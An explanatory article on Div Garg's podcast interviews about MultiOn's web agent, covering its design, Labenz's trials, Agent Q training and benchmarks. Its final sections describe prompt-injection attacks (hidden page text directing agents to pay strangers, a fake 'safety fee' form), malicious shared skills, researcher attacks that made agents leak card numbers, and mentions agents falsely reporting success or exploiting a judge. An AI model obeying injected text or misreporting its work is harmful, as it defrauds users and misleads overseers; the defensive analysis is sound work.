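# Div Garg's interviews on The Cognitive Revolution podcast

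## What were the interviews, and what could MultiOn do at the time?

Div Garg is a computer scientist who co-founded MultiOn, a start-up whose software operated websites for its users. The software ordered food, sent contracts out for signature and booked flights. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Nathan Labenz interviewed him three times on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Labenz's podcast about AI. They discussed how the software worked, why it often failed, the risks if it worked too well, and when ordinary people would start to use it.

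MultiOn's product was a web agent, a program built on a language model that operates websites to carry out a task. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, only produces text, so an agent runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model the user's goal and the current state of the page, the model picks the next step, and the program performs the click or the typing. The loop then repeats with the resulting page. *Building AI Browser Agents*, a later online course by Garg and Garg, lists summarising a page, filling out forms and signing up for newsletters as typical jobs.

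Such a program can read a page from a screenshot or from the document object model (DOM), the structured tree of buttons, links and text boxes that a browser builds from the page's code. Agent builders disagree about which is better. TWIML AI's *Proactive Agents for the Web with Devi Parikh* (2025) makes the case that screenshots are better because the DOM is more brittle. MultiOn used both. Either way, the agent reads text written by strangers, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text placed in a page or message as an instruction. For example, a shopping site might contain a hidden line telling any visiting agent to send money somewhere. Garg raised this problem in the first two of the three interviews.

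### Three conversations in seventeen months

The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON* (2023) came out on 13 July 2023, when excitement about agents was near its height. Two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, had started the craze in March by giving GPT-4 an open-ended goal and letting it run. Four days after the interview, Carrier Management (2023) carried a Reuters report on the rush that followed. Matt Schlicht, who wrote an AI newsletter, estimated that there were at least 100 serious projects to commercialise agents. Eight developers told Reuters that current agents were proofs of concept, which often froze or suggested something senseless. MultiOn was then a Chrome extension, open only to a small group of testers, that could order a burger on DoorDash. Garg told Reuters that it could evolve into Jarvis, the AI assistant in the Iron Man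 films.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg, Cofounder and CEO*, which the podcast's *Archive* lists under January 2024, Labenz spoke of a small "trough of disillusionment" with agents. He had predicted the previous spring that agents would start to work by the end of the year, and he conceded that this had not quite happened. Many agent start-ups had gone quiet, but MultiOn kept releasing new versions. Its waiting list had more than 30,000 people by November 2023, according to Krishnan (2024), *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant*.

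Labenz and Garg recorded the third interview, *The Evolution of AI Agents*, on the day before Thanksgiving, and it appeared on 3 December 2024. By then much of the industry had retreated to what Labenz calls intelligent workflows, in which a human lays out the steps in advance and the AI handles only the parts that need some intelligence. MultiOn had partly resisted this change and still accepted any request in plain language. Optimism about agents was also returning. Anthropic had given Claude the ability to operate a computer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were suggesting that 2025 would be the year of agents. Garg agreed, though he still called agents "very early" and compared them to the slow, glitchy early internet.

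### Garg, Labenz and their interests

Garg came to agents from research. At Stanford he was a doctoral student in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. He also created a popular course there, Transformers United (*CS25*), about the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. KDnuggets (2022) lists him as an instructor with Chetanya Rastogi, Advay Pal and Chris Manning. He was on leave from the PhD when Labenz introduced him in July 2023, and his biography on the course's 2025 page says he dropped out. He had earlier worked at Google and in Uber's self-driving division. In an early 2024 interview for Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive*, he said that none of the prototypes he built in that period became a real product and that he meant to learn from those failures.

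In that interview he also described MultiOn as literally the first agent. This is too strong, since OpenAI had tried to train a web agent some years before, as Labenz reminded him in January 2024. That attempt failed because the program succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. Garg's claim may well be right if limited to start-ups. MultiOn had a first limited launch in January 2023, according to Krishnan, who wrote for Amazon, an investor in the company. Krishnan traces the idea to Garg's co-founder Omar Shaya, who began work in July 2022, before he met Garg.

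Labenz is the founder and former chief executive of Waymark, a company that makes videos with AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *About* page. He had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, looking for ways people could misuse it. He was not a neutral observer of MultiOn. He had early access to the product and enjoyed it. He also advised Athena, a company that supplies human executive assistants, and wanted to know whether tools like MultiOn would help its staff or compete with them. He described Athena only as a friend's firm in the first interview and named it in the second. Well over an hour into the third interview, he disclosed that he was "a very small investor" in MultiOn and added that he should probably have said so at the start. He did not say when he had invested, so he may already have been an investor during the earlier interviews.

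The host said he invested mostly to support things he found cool, and he is plainly warm towards Garg in all three transcripts. But he reported failures as readily as successes, including some that Garg could not explain away, so his descriptions of what happened on the screen deserve more trust than his evaluations.

### What happened when Labenz tried it

Labenz's own trials are better evidence than Garg's videos, because a founder chooses which demonstrations to post. On the morning of the first interview, Labenz was on the phone with a teammate and asked MultiOn to add the teammate to a code repository on GitHub. The agent opened the right project, found the page for adding collaborators and located the username. It then got stuck because it kept failing to click the search result, which a user has to do before the invite button becomes available. Labenz clicked the result himself, and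 the agent finished the task after it next read the page.

The extension ran inside Labenz's own browser, where he was already logged in to everything, so he didn't need the special access keys he considered the hardest part of such automation. The agent also continued smoothly after a human changed the page mid-task. But it would not have finished the job if Labenz had walked away after giving the instruction.

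Labenz's other trial that summer went worse. He asked for the web addresses of his three most-liked LinkedIn posts. The agent reached his feed but never returned any addresses, and Labenz could not tell whether it had registered the task as complete. He added that even if it had returned three addresses, he would still have needed a way to check that they were the right ones. Garg agreed, saying that an agent may book the wrong flight and report success, and that this is harder to detect than an agent stopping halfway.

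In January 2024 Labenz ran a much longer task, using a prompt that Garg had suggested. The agent was to read Labenz's last ten tweets, search up to three sources for interesting AI news that he had not already covered, and post up to five short tweets about it. "Broadly, it did work," Labenz said. He thought the tweet it posted was below his usual standard, though none of the 5,000 people it reached questioned where it came from. This was an easy test to pass, because people often scroll past weak tweets without wondering who wrote them, and the founder had picked the task. But unlike the GitHub trial, it did show the agent completing a long chain of actions without stopping.

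For the third interview, Labenz asked a new mobile prototype to find tickets for two football games that week, the Detroit Lions' Thanksgiving game and Michigan against Ohio State. The agent interpreted both requests correctly. It sometimes started from Google and sometimes went directly to a ticket site, and it searched those sites successfully. But in a couple of cases it reported trouble finding tickets that were visible on the screen, and nobody established why. Labenz wondered whether the cause was an iframe (a page embedded inside another page) or the defences that ticket sellers have built up over years against bots that buy for resale. Garg replied that the agent's representation of a page differs from what a person sees, and that an early prototype might have deficiencies the main products no longer had.

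Labenz also sent the agent to Instacart to shop for Thanksgiving dinner. Instacart required an account, so the agent needed his email address and then the confirmation code Instacart sent him. He typed both into the chat, and the agent entered them. He doesn't say what the agent did next, so it's unclear whether it chose sensible groceries.

Five tasks run by one friendly tester on several versions of the product are not enough to estimate a success rate. In these tasks, the agent usually reached the right part of the right site but was much less reliable at the final steps. By late 2024 Labenz found the progress "pretty obvious", but he still did not consider the system a viable substitute for a human assistant. MultiOn had by then published research with better-than-human scores on a shopping benchmark, but Labenz said he would still bet on himself in a contest with the agent. Garg did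 not bet against him. He answered that a benchmark covers a narrow domain and that his team could not tune the agent for every site on the internet.

### The limits Garg admitted

In July 2023 Garg said on The Cognitive Revolution that a user could ask for the same thing ten times and get slightly unpredictable behaviour. He named reliability and predictability as the main problems his company was working on. Any one of Labenz's trials might therefore have gone differently on a second attempt.

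He also said that MultiOn could already handle simple requests, such as booking a flight to Venice on a given date from a given airport. Complex requests, such as a one-week trip to Italy, were still far away because they required complex reasoning over perhaps 20 or more steps, which GPT-4 could not do. The company nevertheless promised on its website to book "your dream travel itinerary in minutes".

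In January 2024 Garg estimated that a simple task took fewer than 20 steps and that research of the kind Labenz had tried might take 100. Many of those steps consist of scrolling down a page to find more tweets. Planning a trip to Italy is harder because the choices depend on each other. If the flight moves to another day, the hotel dates are wrong.

By then he had more practical advice for users on what to ask for. He said MultiOn was very good at short to-do-list errands that stayed on a single website, such as putting five books in an Amazon cart, ordering the ingredients for spaghetti, or sending a confidentiality agreement to a given address. It had trouble when it had to carry information from one site to another, for instance to look up the next event in a calendar and call an Uber if the meeting was in person. Giving the model everything gathered so far was not a reliable fix, because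 Garg had found that models lost focus and reasoned worse when the prompt held too much.

The more general complaint behind these was that nobody had directly trained the models on web environments, so they could take a plausible-looking action without fully understanding how a particular site worked. Garg compared this with a person hunting for a hidden menu on an unfamiliar site, and said that Amazon's cloud console still confused him after more than a thousand visits. He thought the main thing agents lacked was the ability to improve as people do, by trying, failing and remembering.

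Garg was harsher about GPT-4 than Labenz was. He thought it was good at conversation and good at hiding its logical mistakes, and that programmers who relied on its code ended up spending all their time on bugs. Labenz, who used ChatGPT for coding a lot, gave "a somewhat rosier picture". He would supply an example of working code and describe what he wanted instead, and he usually had it after a couple of rounds. He spent some time on bugs, but the speed-up was major. Both men could be right about their own experience, since a programmer can test and correct code before anything depends on it, while a web agent has to get each click right with nobody checking.

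That led Labenz to ask whether small errors were compounding, and Garg answered that it was a combination of everything. The arithmetic is worth doing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, 20 steps give

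$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so an agent that is right nineteen times out of twenty fails at nearly two tasks in three. At 99% per step the figure is about 82%. To finish 95% of 20-step tasks the agent needs $0.95^{1/20}$, or about 99.7%, on each step, and even at that rate it would complete only some 77% of tasks with 100 steps. In January 2024 Garg spoke of agents going from 90 or 95% to nearly 100% once they could learn from experience. He did not say whether he meant steps or whole tasks, and on this model the difference is enormous.

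Neither assumption holds for real agents. The missing click on GitHub was probably not random, and the same page might well have stopped the agent every time. If failures cluster on certain sites, an agent can be reliable on some tasks and useless on others, and it will complete more tasks overall than the formula predicts from its average success rate per step. An agent that can correct its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts. Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn had just run for 500 steps without any issues. Under the simple model, an agent would need to succeed on about 99.9% of steps to have even a 50% chance of doing that. One run chosen by the founder cannot establish such a rate. The agent may have made mistakes and corrected them, or most of the 500 steps may have been easy.

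## How did MultiOn's agent read pages, choose actions and learn?

The system Garg described in July 2023 had three modules. One turned the page into text, a planner chose the next step, and a third carried it out. At first only the planner was a language model, and the rest was hand-written code. By the time of the interview, Garg's team was replacing that code with models too.

### A burger order in 2023

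If a user asks for a burger, the agent might open DoorDash. The code behind the page is long and cluttered, so the representation module combines the DOM with a screenshot to produce a compact text description. Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that he chose text because his team could read it and see what was happening.

The planner, usually GPT-4, receives this description and the user's request. It follows ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model writes a short thought before each action and then looks at the result. For example, it might write that the page has a search box, then type "burger" into it. Garg's team had also tried Claude and open-source models but found GPT-4 the best at long plans.

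The planner writes its choice as a command in the action grammar, MultiOn's own small command language. A program checks the command and translates it into a browser event such as a click, and then the loop starts again. Garg also counted the check as a safeguard. He said that the command language worked much better across different sites than having the model write JavaScript. He didn't list the commands on air, but *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), a paper by MultiOn and Stanford researchers including Garg, lists those of a later agent. It could click, type, clear a field, submit, scroll, go to an address or ask the user for help.

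MultiOn gave each element on the page an ID, and the planner used these IDs to specify the target of a command, so it could choose the search box without needing the box's position on the screen. The alternative is to predict the exact point to click. In January 2024 Garg thought this was beyond the vision models of the day, which could recognise a shopping cart in a picture but not locate it precisely. Nine months later, in October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that worked from screenshots and gave the coordinates to click.

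In December 2024, Garg still preferred a mixture of the DOM and screenshots, because the DOM contains labels that a screenshot lacks. But he said that an agent using the DOM might read ten screens' worth of a page without scrolling, or click on an element that no human could see, and yet miss something obvious to a person.

### Staying on the task and knowing when it was done

Garg's main complaint about AutoGPT and BabyAGI was that after a mistake they pursued a new goal and never returned to the original one. MultiOn prompted its model to get as close as possible to the original objective and never give up. Garg said this helped a lot, though he gave no measurements. It didn't prevent every failure, since the agent in Labenz's GitHub trial stayed on task but still couldn't make the click it needed.

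The agent also had to decide when to stop, so the planner predicted whether it had finished. Garg's team was also experimenting with a critic, a second model that compared the actions so far with the request and sent corrections back to the planner. Garg called this "pretty reliable in practice". That is easier to believe for booking a flight, where a confirmation code shows whether the agent has booked something, than for finding Labenz's three most-liked LinkedIn posts, where the critic would have to repeat most of the search to check the answer.

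### Memory and skills

MultiOn's first form of memory was a scratch pad where users wrote their preferences and standing instructions, such as always adding a Zoom link to calendar invitations. Garg's team was building a second layer that would learn from use. For example, if the agent had asked for a user's address to deliver a burger, it could use the address later to find a nearby barber.

By January 2024, MultiOn had added memory to the agent's action grammar. At any step, the model could store or retrieve information instead of clicking, much as a processor moves data in and out of memory. Garg said this let the agent handle longer tasks without crowding the prompt.

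A skill was a different kind of memory, a reusable instruction for a particular job. The idea resembled Voyager, an Nvidia project in which an agent playing Minecraft saved code that had worked and reused it later. But MultiOn's skills were mostly plain language, about a note card's worth of text. Labenz was puzzled about why MultiOn stored the general outline of a task like booking a flight, since he said GPT-4 already knew the outline and got bogged down in the details.

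Garg's first reason was that a plain-language skill can contain the missing detail, such as telling the agent to click on a drop-down menu instead of typing into it. His second was that it survives changes to a website better than code does, because the model generates fresh commands from the same instruction. If the instruction goes out of date, a user with no technical background can rewrite it. The drawback is that the model has to work out the commands again each time. Garg suggested saving them for reuse, which would bring back some of the fragility he wanted to avoid.

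In January 2024, Garg promised a Voyager-style library of skills in about a month. When Labenz raised Voyager again that December, Garg talked instead about workflows in which the agent asks the user to choose between options.

### What a step cost

MultiOn reduced its use of GPT-4 partly because of cost. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, Garg said that MultiOn now used its own fine-tuned versions of open-source models for much of the work and kept GPT-4 mainly for planning. He thought the company's models were about as good as GPT-4 on the remaining work, but gave no scores. The average prompt was no more than 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers charge for.

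Each step cost at most 10 cents, or 2 to 3 cents on MultiOn's own models. A simple task of 20 steps therefore cost up to $2, or 40 to 60 cents on MultiOn's models, and a research task of 100 steps cost up to $10, or $2 to $3. If the agent completed only half of its 20-step tasks, and the failed attempts ran just as long, each completed task, such as ordering a burger, would cost up to $4. Garg said that nobody could support millions of consumers on GPT-4 at those prices.

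Labenz asked whether the work on short prompts would become pointless once better models arrived. Garg replied that a compact description of the page would make better models cheaper and faster to run too. He wanted the agent to work at ten times human speed, so he cared about keeping the description compact even where accuracy was already good enough.

### How Agent Q learned

Unlike prompts and skills, Agent Q, MultiOn's main research project of 2024, changed the underlying model. It let the model try many routes through a website, then trained it on what worked. The main test was booking a table on OpenTable, a live reservation site.

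1. The agent reads the page and proposes several possible actions.
2. A critic, which is the same language model with a different prompt, ranks them. It picks the most useful action, removes it from the list and picks again until it has ranked them all.
3. The program chooses an action to explore and follows that route to the end of the task.
4. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, looks at the final screen and the history of actions. It gives a score of 1 if the date and time, party size and user details are right and the agent has clicked to complete the reservation. Otherwise it gives 0.
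5. The program updates the value of every action along the route and explores again.

This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs have long used, with web pages in place of board positions. In step 3 the program chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h')}}.$$

Here $h$ is the current page plus the agent's past actions, $h'$ is the state the action leads to, and $N$ counts visits. $Q$ is the average score of the routes that included the action. If three of four such routes succeeded, $Q$ is 0.75, and a failure on the fifth lowers it to 0.6. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited branches, and $c$ sets its size. Without the bonus, the program would keep returning to the first route that worked.

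The search leaves behind a tree of better and worse choices. For training, Putta and colleagues blended each action's average score with the critic's ranking. Whenever two actions on the same page differed by enough, they became a training pair, with a preferred action $a^w$ and a rejected action $a^l$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^l\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid h)}\right),$$

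averaged over all pairs. In this formula $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an action, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model that collected the data. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

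Garg gave a fair summary on the podcast when he said that ordinary fine-tuning only shows a model what to do, while DPO also shows it what to avoid. He then presented DPO on whole trajectories as the paper's modification, but in the paper this is one of the methods that Agent Q outperforms. The full method compares individual steps. An attempt can fail because of one bad click among a dozen good ones, and comparing whole trajectories penalises the good clicks along with the bad one.

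### The booking and shopping results

The base model for the OpenTable test was Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Putta and colleagues report these success rates:

| Agent | Success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 62.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuned Llama plus DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
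| Agent Q without the critic's rankings in training | 75.2% |
| Full Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with search at run time | 84.3% |
| Full Agent Q with search at run time | 95.4% |

The agent's success rate rose from 18.6% to 81.7% after a single day of data collection. About three quarters of that gain came from the simplest part of the method, fine-tuning on 600 successes. The more original parts added 14.5 points, removing almost half of the remaining failures. Search at run time then cut the failure rate from 18.3% to 4.6%. An average booking took 13.9 steps, so by the compounding formula the whole improvement is equivalent to raising per-step reliability from 89% to 99.7%.

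GPT-4V supplied both the training signal and the final scores, which is a weakness because an agent trained to satisfy a judge may learn the judge's mistakes. The researchers compared judges with human assessments and chose GPT-4V because it was more accurate than Llama, but the agent could still learn the mistakes GPT-4V does make.

The other test used WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent must find a particular product. Labenz said that Agent Q reached about 95% in both tests, and Garg didn't correct him. The paper reports 50.5% for WebShop, against 50.0% for the average human. That result also used a different and weaker base model, xLAM, which had scored 0% on OpenTable. With 1,087 test tasks, a half-point lead is about five tasks, which is well within chance, so it is fairer to say that Agent Q matched the average human than that it beat humans.

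The WebShop results show clearly why search matters. Even after DPO training on whole trajectories, the agent nearly always chose from the first page of results without opening the next. Adding search raised xLAM's score from 28.6% to 48.4% with no further training, and Agent Q's training added only about two more points.

### Why the wins did not carry over

Search at run time requires the agent to be able to undo its actions. A chess program can consider a move and discard it, but an agent on a live site has to act to find out what happens. Putta and colleagues warn that the method needs many interactions and the ability to roll back actions, which real sites don't always allow. They name emails, payments and filings as cases where mistakes would be hard to reverse, and say that this limits where anyone can safely use Agent Q. The 95.4% therefore applies to a kind of task where trying again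 is easy, because a diner can cancel a table.

Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent did better on benchmarks than on the open web because his team had trained the model on each site in the test. The OpenTable result supports him, since OpenTable is a real website with all the usual complications and the agent did very well there after practice. Lack of practice probably explains its weaker results on other sites.

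Garg expected some of the agent's skill to transfer from one site to another. Most shops have a search bar, a list of products and a checkout, so training on Amazon should help on Target. He believed that after training on enough sites, an agent would be able to handle the others. This is plausible, but Agent Q didn't test it, because the researchers trained and tested the agent on the same site each time. Garg's company therefore pursued narrow agents for particular uses, such as restaurant reservations.

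### Where the training data came from

In July 2023 MultiOn had 50,000 samples of web interaction and was starting to fine-tune Falcon 40B, an open model. Garg planned to train on users' corrections, so that the product would improve and attract more users, who would supply more corrections. He said almost no one else was doing this.

By December 2024 MultiOn had collected "some millions of trajectories" through its teaching feature, in which users showed the agent how to do something. Garg found them very noisy, so his team built filters to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. It also used paid annotators. By comparison, in Agent Q, 600 attempts that had passed a check more than tripled Llama's success rate on one site. MultiOn's millions of unchecked trajectories covered a much wider range of tasks, but they had not produced an agent that Labenz would trust with his errands.

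Labenz wondered why nobody was offering to pay him $1,000 a month to record his computer use. Garg thought a market for such recordings had appeared only in the previous month or two. He expected recordings of ordinary computer use to be cheap, because many people could supply them and companies could buy them in countries with lower wages. He expected high prices only for private data showing how a particular person worked.

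### Practice on replica websites

An agent can learn from recordings what people did, but not whether its own attempt succeeded. In December 2024 Garg said that agents lacked a good reward signal more than anything else. Chess has a winner and code can pass or fail a test, but a website rarely shows whether the agent has bought the right shoes. He also warned that a learning program will exploit any flaw in its scoring.

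His next company, AGI, Inc., built a partial answer. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 112 tasks on replicas of 11 popular websites. Garg called it a "mini-Internet" in *Introducing REAL Bench*. In one task, the agent must book the place where the user last stayed in London, for given dates, and remind the landlord of that stay. Because the researchers control the replica, a program can check whether the booking exists by comparing the site's state before and after the task. A language model grades written answers against a rubric. Researchers can also reset a replica, which removes most of the rollback problem.

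*WebArena* (2023) had already tested agents on self-contained websites, because live ones change unpredictably and block bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell humans from bots. Garg considered the existing tests too academic or toy-like. He told Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc* that an agent able to do a task on one of his replicas should also be able to do it on the real site. Success on a replica doesn't guarantee this, because a replica leaves out the bot defences and sudden redesigns that make the real site hard. Labenz suspected that such defences had caused the failed search for football tickets.

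Checking the state of a site can also give wrong results. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how reliably agents perform on existing benchmarks, used REAL's language-model judge for all 112 tasks because the judge was more accurate than the hard-coded check.

When REAL launched, no frontier model completed more than 41% of its tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* database later listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75%, but on a set of 233 items, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* reports 99.8% for the company's own agent on 1,000 shopping tasks on a replica. As with OpenTable, the near-perfect score is for one kind of task, and in this case AGI, Inc. built both the agent and the test.

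Larger companies took up the same approach for training. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were building replicas of popular sites. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes "gyms" in which agents practise simple interactions until they are dependable. According to Khandelwal's *Agents, codebases, and teams* (2026), Amazon closed the San Francisco lab behind its web agent in July 2026 but kept selling the agent. Researchers also continued to build tests of this kind, such as the one in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which has 10 websites and 1,800 tasks and tracks where in a task an agent fails.

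By autumn 2026 the replicas were much bigger. Monakhova reported in *Google создала «копию интернета» для обучения ИИ-агентов* that Google had built a copy of the internet with thousands of sites. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use* that OpenAI had announced a simulated internet in October and said that frontier models should train without access to the real one. In January 2024 Garg had asked why one couldn't simply train an agent on the live internet if it stuck to reversible tasks or stopped before the final step. He was right that agents needed practice, but the industry moved much of it onto copies.

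### Garg's claims about reinforcement learning

Garg predicted in January 2024 that reinforcement learning would help agents a lot but language models not that much. He argued that an agent has to explore and improve a long process, and he saw less use for that in chat. He added that reinforcement learning needed a model that was already perhaps 90% of the way there.

The part about agents has held up well. Agent Q did better than he expected, since it started from a model that succeeded 18.6% of the time and needed only a round of ordinary fine-tuning before preference training. The part about language models was wrong when he said it. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning from human ratings to make ChatGPT in 2022, and the Agent Q paper, which Garg co-authored, describes reinforcement learning as a significant component of training modern generative AI.

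By early 2025 Garg had changed his mind. He told Cerebral Valley that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the first to show that reinforcement learning works with large language models at scale, and called this a fundamental breakthrough. OpenAI had already trained its o1 model this way in 2024, but DeepSeek published a method that others could follow. Garg's original distinction failed because a hard mathematics problem resembles a web task more than he had allowed. The model takes many steps, can pursue a wrong approach, and reaches an answer that a program can check.

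In December 2024 he made a related mistake about o1. He called it very good at mathematics, said people had found it not very good at other things, and thought it was not too different from existing models. He said the full version might do better than the preview then available. But OpenAI's launch results had already shown large gains in programming and science questions. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a web-browsing agent built on o1's successor, o3, and trained with the same reinforcement-learning methods. By 2026 the leading companies used their general reasoning models as agents.

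Garg had also said in that interview that the choice of base model no longer mattered much, because most performed similarly. But in his own experiment, before any training on OpenTable, xLAM booked no tables, Llama succeeded in fewer than one attempt in five, and GPT-4o succeeded in more than three in five.

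## What dangers did Garg see, and how well did his safeguards hold up?

Garg worried more about prompt injection than about malicious skills. In July 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that someone could hide a link to a crypto wallet on a website, with an instruction for visiting agents to spread it. Labenz had asked about the skills that MultiOn's users could write and share. Someone might add a line to a skill telling the agent to send all the user's money to a stranger on Venmo, a payment app whose payments are hard to undo.

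Garg suggested locking some skills against editing, or letting people change only their own, so that they could harm only themselves. But he also wanted a public directory from which the agent would automatically pull the best skill for each website. Restricting edits doesn't help much in such a directory, because the danger comes from the person who wrote the skill. In early 2026 security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in the public directory of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, so Labenz's worry was justified. Garg still had good reason to put injection first, because injected text can be on any page the agent visits, while a bad skill does nothing until a user or an agent picks it.

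### How MultiOn tried to stop injection

MultiOn's earliest defence was to check the commands written in its action grammar. Garg said this let his team make sure that a command contained no malicious activity, privacy violation or hacking attempt before the browser ran it. Such a check can reject a command that doesn't fit the grammar or that opens a blocked site. But suppose a user asks for a burger, and text on the page causes the planner to buy a gift card as well. The command is to click a button marked "Pay", as it would be for the burger alone. The check can establish that this command is well formed and permitted, but not whether the user wanted a gift card.

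By January 2024 MultiOn also had classifiers, models that try to recognise injected text. Garg said they could catch any injection, but he also said MultiOn had not yet seen a real attack, so he had no evidence from real attackers that the classifiers worked. MultiOn was still in a private beta, with few users for an attacker to steal from.

The verification step was a more promising defence. A second model, perhaps GPT-4 again, evaluated the planner's proposed actions before the browser carried them out. Unlike the check on commands, this model can take the user's request into account, but it is hard to decide what else to show it. Labenz imagined a small business that used its contact form to demand $99 by Venmo and tell the MultiOn agent that the payment was part of MultiOn's own safety procedure. A verifier that sees only the user's request and the proposed payment can't check whether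 the form really requires a fee. If it reads the page to find out, it reads the same false explanation that fooled the planner. Garg's only answer to this problem was "I can imagine."

He also relied on fast patching. If someone found a way to make MultiOn misbehave, his team could change the agent's behaviour at once, much as he said OpenAI fixed publicised tricks within a day. Fast patching limits the number of victims, but somebody has to notice the attack first, and a patch doesn't recover lost money. Other companies have been slower. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that the security firm LayerX had made all six AI tools it tested leak data, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

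### The ransom call

An agent can also do harm because its own user wants it to. Shortly before the January 2024 interview, Labenz tested an app that makes phone calls with an AI voice. He told it to call his own number, say that it had his child and demand $1 million for the child's safe return, and it did. Labenz contacted the developer, who was not very responsive, and set a deadline after which he would publicly name the app.

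Labenz asked Garg what every developer should do at a minimum. Garg recommended running a moderation model, such as the cheap one OpenAI offered, on whatever the agent's model produces, and adding a line or two to the prompt telling the model not to do harmful things. Labenz suggested having a model read each request first, for about a tenth of a cent, then refusing the bad ones and flagging the account.

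Labenz had already tried OpenAI's moderation model on a prompt from his GPT-4 testing. The prompt told GPT-4 that it belonged to a criminal gang and should extract information from a target, by deception if necessary. The moderation model gave the prompt slightly raised scores but let it pass. Labenz had run the test a couple of months earlier and said he ought to repeat it. He also cited a contest run by Sander Schulhoff, in which thousands of people tried to get around rules written into prompts and found that a little ingenuity was usually enough. Garg partly conceded the point, saying that generic attacks were easy to avoid but that sophisticated prompts aimed at a particular system were a harder problem.

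Both measures are still worth having. The calling app had no guardrails, and even a weak filter might have discouraged a casual user. MultiOn had systems to control what its agent did, but Garg admitted that his team had not built many guardrails yet because "we wanted to make it work first".

That order makes some sense, because an agent that can't finish a purchase can't commit much fraud. Labenz had concluded from his testing that GPT-4 was safe to release because its power was limited, not because OpenAI had it under control. But he thought this was a reason to build the guardrails early. One better model could make many existing agents start working at about the same time, and their developers would have to add protection in a hurry. His calling app also suggests that an agent with few skills can still be useful to a criminal.

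Large developers now test their models for misuse before release. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and found that it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Criminals still try to misuse AI, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including scams and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

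### Attacks on MultiOn and later agents

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on MultiOn for *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* and called it powerful "but also extremely vulnerable". It leaked private data, including credit card numbers, and reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF. They couldn't say how often the attacks worked because MultiOn went offline before they began counting.

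When researchers tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, it gave away private data, ran an untrusted program and sent fraudulent emails from the user's account in 10 of 10 trials of each. The agent had already come across the researchers' text in these trials, so an ordinary user's risk was lower than these rates.

Two of MultiOn's apparent strengths made it an easier target. In 2023 Garg said users could keep credit cards and passwords in the agent's memory because everything stayed on their side and was private. That helps if someone breaks into MultiOn's servers, but not if the agent types the card number into a fraudulent form. The Chrome extension, which Labenz liked because it was already logged in to everything, would have given an attacker the same access. For this reason, Li and colleagues considered it an ideal target for email fraud, but the service went down before they could try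 an attack.

The same researchers explain that a model that checks only an agent's output will miss attacks like these, because the agent types the same card number on a scammer's page as it would in a real shop. They recommend giving an agent a list of permitted sites instead of forbidden ones, and having it ask before it opens a new site or downloads a file. MultiOn used a list of forbidden sites, mainly banks. This kept the agent out of the user's bank account, but a thief can use a card number without going to the bank's website. A list of permitted sites is safer, but it would have ruled out much of what Garg was offering, and a permitted site can still contain text written by strangers.

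Developers have since measured how often prompt injection works, and the results depend heavily on the task and on how many tries the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Garg was right to worry about targeted attacks, since a determined attacker can keep trying.

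Claude's Chrome extension did better. Anthropic tested it against an automated attacker that combined many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate and calls this a meaningful risk. If that rate held on the open web, a hostile page visited by 10,000 agents would still successfully attack about 100 of them.

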